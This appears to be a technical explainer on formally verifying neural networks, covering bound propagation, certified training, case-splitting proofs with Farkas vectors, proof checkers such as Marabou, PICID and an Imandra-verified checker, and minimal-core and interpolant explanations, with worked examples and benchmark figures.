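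*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) uses three points on a line to prove that interval propagation has a limit no choice of network can remove. A ReLU network must give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0, and must keep the same sign at every distance below 1 from each point. Such networks exist, but interval propagation can't prove the whole property for any of them.

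The proof starts from the points where the output changes sign, −1 and 1. The output is continuous, so it must be 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points like these, some interval strictly between them has a computed range that includes that output. Here, the computed range for some interval inside the positive region must therefore include 0. The output is positive everywhere on that interval, but the verifier can't prove it.

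One network with the property is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 minus the absolute value of x. For inputs within a distance d of 0, interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately, as if both could equal d at once. The lower limit on the output is therefore 1 − 2d, which is positive only if d is below 0.5. Another network with the property may give a positive limit for a larger d, but none does so for every d below 1.

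Linear relaxation does better on this network. The two upper lines are (x + d)/2 and (d − x)/2, which add up to d, so the output is at least 1 − d, which is positive for every d below 1. The theorem is therefore a reason to use lines rather than intervals, but it doesn't show that bound propagation must fail in general.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied the limits of methods that approximate each nonlinear layer separately, as CROWN does. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds any such method could give on how much a test image's pixels could change before its label might change. These bounds were only slightly better than those of an existing fast method, and attacks needed changes 1.5 to 5 times larger than the bounds to alter the label. Faster solvers would therefore not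 have closed the gap. The paper also proved that the dual form of the problem, which some verifiers solve instead, has the same limit.

The two-unit network above shows the cause. For a single ReLU whose input ranges from −2 to 2, no upper line is better than the one in the proof, but the two lines together give an upper bound of 3, above the true maximum of 2. Splitting avoids this limit, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it without splitting, by using the range of each input to a unit as well as the range of their sum. In the example, x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives an upper bound of 2, which is exact.

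No refinement is likely to make every proof fast to compute. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a property is NP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to many other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

### Training a network so that the proof works

Instead of improving the bounds, engineers can change the network. Certified training rewards a network during training for being easy to prove safe. Gowal and colleagues compute intervals for the scores of each training image and then form a worst case, in which the correct label gets its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. The training loss, which the training process tries to reduce, combines the ordinary scores z with the worst-case scores ẑ:

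L = κ · loss(z) + (1 − κ) · loss(ẑ)

Training starts with κ = 1, so that the network first learns to classify. κ is then gradually lowered, usually to 1/2, while the permitted pixel change increases from 0 to its target. The weights adjust until even crude intervals are narrow enough for a proof. In 2018 this simple method gave better verified results than training with more precise bounds, because it needed little enough computation to use on larger networks.

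Certified training lowers accuracy. Mirman and colleagues report that the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, is above 95%. The 2026 competition includes networks from a recent certified training method. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, one of them labels 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%, meaning that the label is correct and provably stays the same. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labels 57.2% correctly, with 35.5% certified.

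Part of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy comes from the verifier. A wider network trained for 2/255 has higher ordinary accuracy than the narrower one, at 85.4%, but lower certified accuracy, at 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. If both networks were robust on all the images that timed out, certified accuracy would be about 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one. The certified figures therefore count only what the verifier could prove in 1,000 seconds per image, and the true robustness may be higher.

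Retraining changes the network's weights, so a certificate for the retrained network explains why that network never gives the banned output, but it doesn't explain anything about the original.

### When a bound fails

A bound's failure to prove a property isn't evidence that the property is false. In the running example, the interval bound of 2 isn't evidence that the output can reach 1.5, let alone 2. The competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It left 94 of the 186 aircraft queries unsettled. Stronger tools settled all 94, and the property held in 85.

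The next step that takes the least computation is usually to look for a counterexample. One common method, projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that brings the output closer to the banned range, without leaving the allowed region. Another candidate is the input where the relaxed bound is largest. In the two-unit network, the bound reaches 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, but the network outputs only 2 there, so that input is not a counterexample.

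One counterexample proves that a model can produce the behavior, but a search can miss counterexamples that exist. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 for which a 200-step search, restarted ten times, found no permitted change that altered the label. Exhaustive search then found one that made the network classify the 8 as a 2. One competition benchmark includes deliberately hidden counterexamples, of which SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

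The verifier can next adjust the slopes, which takes fairly little compute, and then split the problem into cases, which may take far longer. If time runs out, the engineer can still try to prove the property over a smaller region, as long as it covers the inputs that matter in use. Otherwise, they can retrain the network, accept some loss of accuracy, and start the proof again with the new weights.

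## Proving it case by case and having the proof checked

A verifier can split a problem into enough cases that each one is linear, so a standard solver can settle it exactly. If every case leads to a contradiction, the network cannot give the banned output. Other people can then check the proof tree, which records the cases and their contradictions, without running or trusting the verifier.

### Splitting the problem into linear cases

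The verifier starts by writing the network and the query as a list of constraints. In the running example, let f1, f2 and f3 be the outputs of the three units. A linear equation connects them to y:

f1 + f2 − f3 − y = 0

Each unit also adds a ReLU constraint: f1 = ReLU(x1), f2 = ReLU(−x1) and f3 = ReLU(x2). The query bounds the inputs between −1 and 1 and the units' outputs between 0 and 1. To represent a banned output, it restricts y to between 1.5 and 2, where 2 is the upper limit from interval arithmetic.

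Without the ReLU constraints, the query is a linear program, a problem of finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Solvers can handle very large linear programs, so the verifier ignores the ReLU constraints at first and solves the rest. If the linear program has no solution, neither does the full query, and the answer is UNSAT. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, that solution is a counterexample.

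In the example, neither happens. The solver might return f1 = 1, f2 = 0.5, f3 = 0 and y = 1.5, which satisfies the equation. But f1 can be 1 only if x1 is 1, and f2 can be 0.5 only if x1 is −0.5, so no input produces these numbers. The verifier then picks a unit and splits the problem into two cases. For ReLU(x1), the active case adds x1 ≥ 0 and f1 = x1, and the inactive case adds x1 ≤ 0 and f1 = 0. These linear constraints replace the ReLU constraint. The verifier solves a linear program for each case, and splits again wherever the solution breaks another ReLU constraint.

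This process always ends, because once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the linear program describes the network exactly. A network of n units has 2^n such combinations, but a contradiction often appears when only a few units are fixed, which rules out every combination of the rest. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) gives an example with four units, which have 16 combinations. Fixing one of the units as inactive leads to a contradiction that rules out eight combinations at once, and the whole proof needs only four final cases.

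Verifiers are designed to split as little as possible. The lines from bound propagation prove the running example without any splits, and a verifier can add such lines to the linear program as extra inequalities. It needs to split only when the lines are not enough to complete the proof.

### Multipliers that expose a contradiction

When a solver reports that a linear program has no solution, it is again making a claim about infinitely many possibilities. The Farkas lemma, named after the mathematician Gyula Farkas, shows what evidence can support the claim. Isac and colleagues adapted it in 2022 to variables with upper and lower bounds. Let V be the list of variables, l their lower bounds and u their upper bounds. Write the equations as AV = 0, where each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one equation. Then exactly one of these statements is true:

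- Some V satisfies both AV = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.
- Some list of multipliers w makes wᵀAV negative for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

The list w is a Farkas vector. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives a single equation, c1·v1 + … + cn·vn = 0. To find the largest value the left side can take, the checker sets each variable with a positive coefficient to its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient to its lower bound:

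Σ (c_j · u_j, over positive c_j) + Σ (c_j · l_j, over negative c_j)

If the total is below 0, the left side can never equal 0, so the equations have no solution within the bounds.

A checker needs only this easy half of the lemma. The harder half guarantees that a Farkas vector exists whenever there is no solution, so the verifier can always supply one.

In the running example, the proof tree has one split and two final cases, or leaves:

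| Case | Multipliers | Combined equation | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 0 | 1, 1 | −y + x1 + f2 − f3 = 0 | −1.5 + 1 + 0 − 0 = −0.5 |
| x1 ≤ 0 | 1 | −y + f1 + f2 − f3 = 0 | −1.5 + 0 + 1 − 0 = −0.5 |

For x1 ≥ 0, the split adds the equation x1 − f1 = 0. Adding it to the network's equation replaces f1 with x1, so the left side becomes −y + x1 + ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x2). This must equal 0 but is at most −0.5, which is a contradiction. For x1 ≤ 0, the split sets f1 to 0, and the network's equation gives a contradiction by itself. The 0.5 is the difference between the network's largest possible output, 1, and the smallest banned output.

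A verifier can produce Farkas vectors with little extra work. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs, repeatedly adds multiples of some equations to others, so every equation it derives is a combination of the original ones. The verifier only has to keep track of the multipliers. When a derived equation contradicts the bounds, its multipliers form the Farkas vector.

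### How the verifier's lemmas enter the proof

The calculation for x1 ≥ 0 uses the bound f2 ≤ 0, which the verifier derived after the split. With the original bound, f2 ≤ 1, the largest value would be −1.5 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 0.5, and there would be no contradiction. The tighter bound holds because when x1 is at least 0, the input to ReLU(−x1) is at most 0, so its output is 0. Combining linear equations can't give this bound, because it depends on how a ReLU works.

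Isac and colleagues record such a step as a lemma. The lemma contains the bound that triggered the step, here −x1 ≤ 0, a Farkas vector that proves this bound, the new bound, f2 ≤ 0, and the name of the rule that derives the second bound from the first. The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules, each of which is a simple fact about ReLUs. Another rule uses the fact that a ReLU's input never exceeds its output, so if the output is at most 5, the input is too. After accepting a lemma, the checker can use the new bound in that case and in any cases later split from it.

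In this small network, the lemma also provides most of the explanation, because it states the relation that intervals do not capture. Without it, the verifier would have to split again, on ReLU(−x1), and the tree would have three leaves instead of two.

Bounds that follow from linear equations alone don't need lemmas. A verifier may derive thousands of them, each from earlier ones, and many never contribute to the final contradiction, so storing a proof of every step would waste memory. Isac and colleagues instead store two Farkas vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. The verifier updates these vectors whenever a bound improves, so the current bounds can always be proved directly from those given by the query, the splits and the lemmas.

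Their toy network shows how this shortens a proof. One input, x1, is at least 2, and the other, x2, is at most 1. A unit receives b1 = x1 − x2, which is therefore at least 1. If that unit is active, it outputs f1 = b1, and the next unit receives b2 = −2f1, which is at most −2. The verifier derived this bound in three steps, but the stored multipliers combine the equations into b2 = −2x1 + 2x2, so the checker gets the bound in one step, as −2·2 + 2·1 = −2. If the next unit were active, b2 would have to be at least 0, which contradicts the bound.

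To check a whole tree, the program first confirms that the constraints at the top match the query. It then works down through the splits, confirming at each one that the two branches are the active and inactive states of a ReLU in the network, so that the proof can't leave out a case. It checks the lemmas, updates the bounds, and at each leaf does the multiplication and addition described above. The check doesn't depend on why the verifier split on one unit rather than another. The program also never divides, which makes rounding errors less of a problem.

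### Proofs about the aircraft networks

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a verifier that uses the simplex algorithm and case splitting. They tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them, and the proof trees for those had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 per query.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, from 16 of the queries, because their Farkas vectors did not give a contradiction. The team thought rounding errors were the likely cause. They then gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose solver, which showed in under 20 seconds per leaf that all 77 were contradictory. Marabou's answers to these queries were therefore correct despite the errors in its proofs.

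A solver like cvc5 is much too slow to verify the networks by itself. In preliminary tests reported in *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues found that cvc5 could not settle any ACAS Xu query within two hours. It could repair the proofs because the verifier had already divided the problem into small pieces. This suggests using a fast verifier for the search and a slower, more reliable solver for the few leaves that fail the check.

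Producing the proofs made verification 5.7% slower on average, and checking them usually took considerably less time than finding them. The true slowdown may be larger, because the team had to switch off some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods, which could not yet record the steps needed for a proof.

### Why some proofs may have to be enormous

A proof with 13,000 leaves is already far too long for a person to read, and the aircraft networks have only 300 units each. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the number of splits, which largely determines the size of a proof, can grow exponentially with the number of units. Isac and colleagues have cut proofs by 37% to 82% by removing unneeded facts, but complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that every proof can be short.

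The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Short" means the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. The question "Does this network have a counterexample?" is in NP, because a counterexample proves that the answer is yes. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

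Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly translate any question in NP into a question about a network. If every UNSAT answer had a short proof, every "no" answer to a question in NP would have one too, and NP would equal coNP. When Isac and colleagues made this argument in 2022, whether the two classes are equal was a major open problem, and complexity theorists generally expected them to differ. Proving that they differ would also prove that P and NP differ, because P = NP would make NP and coNP equal.

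Graph coloring shows the same contrast. If a graph can't be colored with two colors, it contains an odd loop, which is a short proof that no such coloring exists. With three colors, the problem is NP-complete. A coloring still proves that a graph can be colored, but a short proof for every graph that can't be would again make NP equal to coNP.

Proofs for networks can be long because there may be exponentially many leaves, even though each leaf has a short proof with one multiplier per equation. A different kind of proof might avoid some of the splitting, as the lines from bound propagation do in the running example. But if NP and coNP differ, some networks that cannot produce a banned output have no short proof of this in any format. Anyone who wants a complete negative explanation for such a network would have to accept a very long one or change the network.

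The argument is about the worst case, so a particular useful property may still have a short proof. For example, three weights were enough to show that a token could never score higher than all the others, however large the rest of the language model was.

### Having the user check the proof

Even a proof that nobody can read is useful if a program can check it. George Necula's proof-carrying code, introduced in 1997, applied this idea to software from an untrusted source. The user sets a safety policy, for example that a program must not touch memory outside its own area. The producer supplies the program along with a proof that it obeys the policy. The user runs a small checker on both before running the program.

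The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the consumer doesn't have to trust the producer or the tools that found it. If someone alters the program before it reaches the consumer, the proof will usually no longer be valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also satisfies the policy.

A company that trains a neural network could be the producer, and a customer or regulator could be the consumer. In principle, a language model could even attach a proof to an individual answer. The company could use any verifier, because a bug in the verifier could not make a sound checker accept an invalid proof.

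The consumer needs the network's weights because they are the coefficients in the equations, but a company may want to keep them secret. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues mention work on zero-knowledge proofs, which are meant to convince the consumer that a verification result is correct without revealing the weights.

### How the checkers compare

The consumer has to trust the checker, and the one that Isac and colleagues wrote in 2022 had no proof of its own correctness. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a checker that they proved correct, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover (a tool for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks), so the team could run the checker and prove theorems about it in the same language. Imandra also does exact arithmetic, so the checker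 makes no rounding errors.

The main theorem is that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query at the top of the tree has no solution. The argument works upward from the leaves. At a leaf, the easy half of the Farkas lemma is enough to rule out a solution. At a split, any solution must lie in one of the two branches, so if neither branch has a solution, the case above them has none either.

The extra assurance makes checking much slower. The team tested the Imandra checker on 456 proofs about networks with 137 and 32 ReLU units, and it accepted them all. It took about 25 seconds per proof, while the original checker took 0.03 seconds or less. Marabou had solved each query in about 5.5 seconds on average. The team left out proofs of 5 megabytes or more and switched off the lemmas based on ReLU rules. Without those lemmas, the running example would need its extra split.

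Duong and colleagues prioritized speed instead. Their proofs record only the splits, not Farkas vectors, and their checker solves each leaf again with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. The checker itself has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier. The format is simple enough that they could also add it to α,β-CROWN.

They tested the checker on 400 true properties of 16 networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for finding and checking each proof. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, and the new checker together completed 363. Marabou and its checker completed 70, only one of which concerned a convolutional network. The largest networks were of this type, which is used for image processing. The comparison covers the verifiers as well as the checkers, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the new proof format.

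NeuralSAT's proofs were also short, with a median of 36 leaves, but the checker had much more work to do at each leaf. NeuralSAT can close a leaf by computing bounds while many units are still undecided (a median of 545), and the checker has to settle those units itself. The checker also relies on Gurobi's floating-point arithmetic, so Isac, Refaeli and colleagues argue that it is open to the same rounding errors as the verifier. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against mistakes in any one.

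PICID, the verifier that Isac, Refaeli and colleagues built on Marabou, writes detailed proofs in Alethe, a standard format for solvers that combine logic and arithmetic. Each step lists the rule it uses and the earlier steps it depends on, and the last step is a contradiction. Carcara, an independent program, checks the steps in exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID and has many users outside neural network verification. Other tools can translate Alethe proofs into the language of a theorem prover such as Isabelle, which would allow a stricter check.

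PICID also uses the proofs to speed up its search. When it finds a contradiction, the Farkas vector shows which earlier case choices were involved. Suppose a verifier had split on ReLU(x2) before ReLU(x1) in the running example. The contradictions above hold whether or not ReLU(x2) is active, so the verifier could reuse them in the other branch instead of repeating the search there.

With 16 processors, PICID returned these UNSAT answers on four sets of competition problems:

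| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Proof fully checked | Proof has gaps | Proof rejected | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Cersyve | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| safeNLP (text) | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

PICID gave 598 UNSAT answers. Carcara finished checking the proofs for 532 of them, and 527 passed completely. That is just over 99% of the proofs it finished checking, but about 88% of all the UNSAT answers. The second figure matters more to someone who wants to rely on a particular answer.

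The gaps in the table are deliberate. Before Marabou writes a Farkas vector into the proof, it tests whether the vector gives a contradiction. If not, it marks that step as a hole, meaning the proof does not justify it. On one Cersyve query, PICID returned UNSAT, a claim of impossibility, although the correct answer was SAT. The proof had holes marking the cases where the mistake could have occurred, so a user who looked at it would have known that it was incomplete and where to investigate.

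Checking can take longer than verification. For the aircraft queries, PICID took an average of 618 seconds to return UNSAT on 16 processors, and Carcara took 1,014 seconds to check the proofs on a single thread. NeuralSAT averaged 76 seconds and returned UNSAT on 135 queries, 25 more than PICID. But its checker took an average of 2,816 seconds and confirmed only 58 of those answers. The checker ran out of time or memory on 22, and the other 55 had no proof.

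The main differences between the checkers are these:

| Checker | What it does at a leaf | Arithmetic | Formally verified? | Largest network tested (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's original checker | Checks the Farkas vector | Floating-point | No | 3,920 |
| Imandra checker | Checks the Farkas vector | Exact | Yes | 137 |
| NeuralSAT's checker | Solves the leaf again | Floating-point | No | 3,920 |
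| Carcara, with PICID | Checks each logical and arithmetic step | Exact | No | 1,024 |

So far, the checker with the strongest guarantee has handled the smallest networks. None of these tests used a network close in size to the largest in the competition, such as VGG16. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that PICID does not scale as well as the leading verifiers, because it leaves out their faster methods of computing bounds, which are harder to turn into detailed proofs.

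### What the user still has to trust

A checked proof still depends on steps the verifier takes before it starts recording the proof. Marabou first simplifies the problem and tightens some of the bounds, and neither its own proofs nor PICID's cover this preprocessing. When preprocessing alone returns UNSAT, there is no proof, which is why some answers in the PICID results lack one.

A preprocessing bug can also lead the checker to accept a proof of a false property. Suppose the ban in the running example started at 0.9. The property would be false, since the output can reach 1. But if preprocessing wrongly set the upper bounds on f1 and f2 to 0.4 instead of 1, the largest value of −y + f1 + f2 − f3 would be −0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 0 = −0.1. A checker that took these bounds as given would find a contradiction and accept the proof. It could avoid this by recomputing the bounds from the input ranges,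 as a checker for bound propagation does.

The theorem about the Imandra checker covers the query only as a set of equations and bounds. Somebody still has to confirm that the equations describe the right network and that the bounds describe the behavior they want to ban.

The user also needs to know whether the checker skipped any steps, because the proof then supports the conclusion only if something else proves those steps. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the Imandra checker that could save time by accepting some parts of a proof without checking them. This version was about 150 times slower than the original checker on the aircraft proofs, so a user might well be tempted to use this option. A report that a proof "passed" should therefore list the steps the checker examined.

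Even when the checker uses exact arithmetic, the deployed network still rounds. Szász and colleagues showed that a network can behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on a real machine. One way to account for rounding is to leave a margin. If engineers show that the program's output differs from the exact output by at most ε on every allowed input, and prove that the exact output stays below 1.5 − ε, then the program's output must stay below 1.5.

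This is easy in the running example because the exact output never exceeds 1. Rounding would have to add 0.5 to reach the banned range, and a double-precision rounding error on numbers of this size is around 10^−16. In a large network, errors can build up across layers, so it may be hard to find a small enough ε. For the networks that Szász and colleagues designed to misbehave, ε would be large, and the stricter proof would rightly fail.

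Finally, the proof has to be about the network in use. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits before deployment to save memory, which creates a different network that needs its own proof. To detect such changes, the producer can include a cryptographic hash of the weight file, a short string that changes if the file does, and the consumer can compare it with the hash of the deployed file.

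A matching hash doesn't cover the code around the network, which prepares the inputs and turns the outputs into actions. If the ACAS Xu software chose the advisory with the highest score instead of the lowest, the aircraft could receive "clear of conflict" while an intruder was straight ahead, even if every step of the proof was correct.

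## Reducing the proof to the constraints it needs

A proof that passes the checker can still be far too long for a person to read, even if its conclusion depends on only a small part of the query. Finding an unsat core, a contradictory subset of the constraints, can identify that part. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, call a core minimal if removing any one of its constraints would remove the contradiction.

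In the running example, the query contains two limits on x1, two limits on x2, the network's equations and the banned output, y ≥ 1.5. The proof doesn't need the limits on x2, because the third unit can only lower y, whatever x2 is. A minimal core therefore keeps both limits on x1 and drops those on x2, and the ban holds for every x2.

### Deleting constraints one at a time

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal core by removing one constraint at a time and running the solver on the rest. If the answer is still UNSAT, the constraint stays out. If the answer is SAT, the algorithm puts the constraint back. With the network's equations left in place throughout, the running example takes five calls:

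| Constraint removed | Solver's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ −1 | SAT: x1 = −1.5 and x2 = 0 give y = 1.5 | Keep |
| x1 ≤ 1 | SAT: x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 0 give y = 1.5 | Keep |
| x2 ≥ −1 | UNSAT | Drop |
| x2 ≤ 1 | UNSAT | Drop |
| y ≥ 1.5 | SAT: x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 give y = 0 | Keep |

One pass over the constraints is enough, because dropping a constraint never rules out a solution. The inputs that showed x1 ≤ 1 to be necessary still show it after the limits on x2 are dropped. An outsider can also check that the core is minimal by running the network on each of these inputs.

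The algorithm needs one solver call per constraint, and each call can take exponential time. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) describes a binary search that tests many constraints at once. It needs roughly k · log n calls, where n is the number of constraints and k is the size of the largest minimal core. With 784 constraints, a core of 10 would take about 100 calls instead of 784, but a core of 180 would take more than 1,700, so the method is useful mainly when the core is small.

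A verifier can also extract a core from its proof. In the running example's proof tree, the Farkas vector for x1 ≥ 0 uses the upper limit on x1, and the one for x1 ≤ 0 uses the lower limit. Neither uses the limits on x2, so the verifier can drop them without another solver call. According to Kolárik and colleagues, some techniques for extracting cores add very little to the solving time but give no guarantee about the core's size. An engineer can extract such a core first and then run the deletion algorithm only on the constraints in it.

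### Why there can be several minimal cores

Suppose a network gives a banned output only when two inputs are both above 2, and the property caps each of them at 1. Either cap is enough to prevent the output, so there are two minimal cores, each with one cap. The deletion algorithm keeps whichever cap it tests last. The other cap can be lifted as long as the kept cap stays, but lifting both would allow the banned output. Someone who sees only the core with the kept cap may conclude that the other cap never matters.

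*FAME* warns of the same mistake with input features. Two features may be irrelevant separately but critical together, so a program can't test every feature separately and then drop all those that pass. The deletion algorithm avoids this because each test also leaves out everything already dropped. The method in *FAME* uses linear bounds on the combined effect of a group of features, and drops the whole group if even the worst combination can't change the label.

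Minimal cores can also differ in size. *FAME* gives an example in which the value of x1 alone guarantees a classification, and so do the values of x2 and x3 together, though neither of those two is enough alone. Both sets are minimal, but only x1 is the minimum, the smallest set that works. One pass of the deletion algorithm finds a minimal set, but finding the minimum often takes too much computation for large networks.

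### Cores made of input features

The same algorithm can explain why a classifier's label for a particular input cannot change. The query fixes every feature at its actual value and requires a different label. The query is UNSAT because the network gives each input only one label. The algorithm then frees the features one at a time, and fixes a feature again if freeing it would let the label change. The features that remain fixed form an abductive explanation, meaning their values guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. This explanation is a minimal core of the constraints that fix the features.

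Kolárik and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

Class 1 scores h1 − 4h2, class 2 scores 4h2 − h1, and the higher score wins. For the input (1, 1, 3), h1 is 5 and h2 is 0, so class 1 wins by 5 to −5.

Freeing x2 can't change the result, because with x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 the second unit outputs ReLU(x2 − 4), which is 0 for every allowed x2. Freeing x1 as well would allow (0, 4, 3), where class 2 wins by 1 to −1. Freeing x3 instead of x1 would allow (1, 4, 0), where class 2 wins by 10 to −10. Testing x2 first therefore gives the explanation x1 = 1 and x3 = 3. Testing x3 first would give x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and testing x1 first would give x2 = 1 and x3 = 3. All three explanations are minimal, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that such alternatives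 can highlight different aspects of the same input.

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the method to images. It lets each freed pixel change by at most a chosen amount ε and calls the verifier Marabou once per pixel. Whenever Marabou finds that freeing a pixel could change the label, it returns an altered image with a different label, so each pixel in a minimal explanation comes with a counterexample showing why it can't be freed.

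These examples help explain why VeriX often keeps pixels from the empty background. For a handwritten "2", the explanation includes background pixels as well as part of the digit. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of these pixels must stay dark so that the image can't become a "0" or a "3". Someone asking what makes the image look like a "2" might ignore them, but they are part of why the label can't be anything else.

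The explanations are still large. On handwritten digits with ε at 5%, they averaged 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds each. On traffic signs with ε at 0.5%, they averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. Their size depends on both the order of testing and ε. VeriX first tests the pixels that least affect the network's confidence when altered, while a random order gave explanations of 294 pixels on the digits. For one image of a "0", the explanation contained no pixels when ε was 1%, because no change that small could alter the label.

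An incomplete verifier is faster but gives larger explanations. When Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou with bound propagation, the average time per digit fell to 106 seconds, but the explanation grew to 331 pixels. The guarantee still holds because VeriX frees a pixel only after a proof. But it also keeps pixels for which the verifier returned "unknown", and some of those may be unnecessary.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) speed up the search by running most of the tests on a smaller network. They merge units that behave similarly and bound the error this introduces, so the small network outputs ranges that contain the original's outputs. If a set of pixels guarantees the label in the small network, it also does so in the original. If the test fails, the program runs the resulting counterexample on the original network. If the label changes there too,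 the pixel has to stay in the set. Otherwise the failure came from the merging, so the program splits some of the merged units and tries again.

The method converges to the same minimal explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm, but in less time:

| Images | Deletion on the full network | With merged units | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 208 seconds | 122 seconds | 41% |
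| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds | 36% |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds | 56% |

With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the average explanation had 204 pixels instead of 409. Anchors, a method that estimates such explanations by sampling, took about a second or less per image, but its explanations guaranteed the label for at most 25% of the images in any of the three collections.

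Minimality is much harder to establish on larger networks. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested a network with about 230,000 ReLU units and allowed 60 seconds per query. A standard explanation of a digit took about four hours to compute and kept 452 pixels. The verifier timed out on all 452 without finding a counterexample, so the explanation does not show which pixels are necessary.

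Their alternative separates the pixels that have a counterexample from those that remain undecided. When a query times out, the program marks the pixel as unknown and lets it keep varying in later queries, so the search for counterexamples can change more pixels. On the same digits, this took about 74 minutes and found counterexamples for 207 pixels on average, leaving 249 unknown. These averages cover only three images. On two much smaller networks, with 20 and 100 ReLU units, De Palma and colleagues also computed standard explanations up to 13 and 16 times faster, partly by starting each search for a counterexample where the previous one had ended.

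### Interpolants

A core contains only constraints that were already in the query, whereas a Craig interpolant can be a new statement. Suppose two sets of constraints, A and B, contradict each other. An interpolant is a formula I that meets three conditions:

- A implies I.
- I contradicts B.
- I uses only variables that appear in both A and B.

To explain a label, let A fix the input features at their actual values, and let B contain the network, the allowed ranges and the constraint that the label is different. The two sets share only the input features, so the interpolant I contains no hidden units. Every allowed input that satisfies I gets the same label.

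In the three-input example, class 2 can win only if 4h2 is greater than h1. Since h1 is never negative, h2 must be positive, which requires x2 to be greater than x1 + x3. But x2 is at most 4, so B implies that x1 + x3 is less than 4. The actual input has x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, which add up to 4, and this is the contradiction. Keeping only A's side of the addition gives the interpolant:

x1 + x3 ≥ 4

Solvers can build interpolants this way from Farkas vectors, by adding up only the constraints that come from A. This interpolant is a better explanation than "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3" because it also shows why those values are enough. Together they are large enough to keep the second unit off, and class 2 can't win unless that unit is on.

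The interpolant is also more general, covering half of the space of allowed inputs, while the abductive explanation covers only a line through it. An explanation that gives each feature its own range, such as x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3, covers three sixteenths of the space, because separate ranges can't express that a large x1 makes up for a small x3.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, computed interpolants for trained networks. One network predicted heart attack risk from 13 medical features and had a single hidden layer of 50 units. Computing an interpolant for it took one solver call, compared with 13 for an abductive explanation. But the interpolants were long, averaging 51 equations and inequalities with an interpolation algorithm the team calls "strong".

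Core extraction can shorten them. If a formula joins its inequalities with "and", dropping one makes it cover more inputs, so a shorter formula is also more general. On the heart-attack model, the results for the "strong" formulas were:

| Reduction | Average number of terms | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 0.04 seconds |
| Quick core, perhaps not minimal | 44.6 | 0.83 seconds |
| Minimal core | 3.8 | 16.77 seconds |

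A doctor could read a rule with four inequalities, but computing it took about 400 times as long as computing the original interpolant. On a network for handwritten digits, the "strong" formulas averaged 209 terms, and neither kind of reduction for a set of 50 images finished within two hours.

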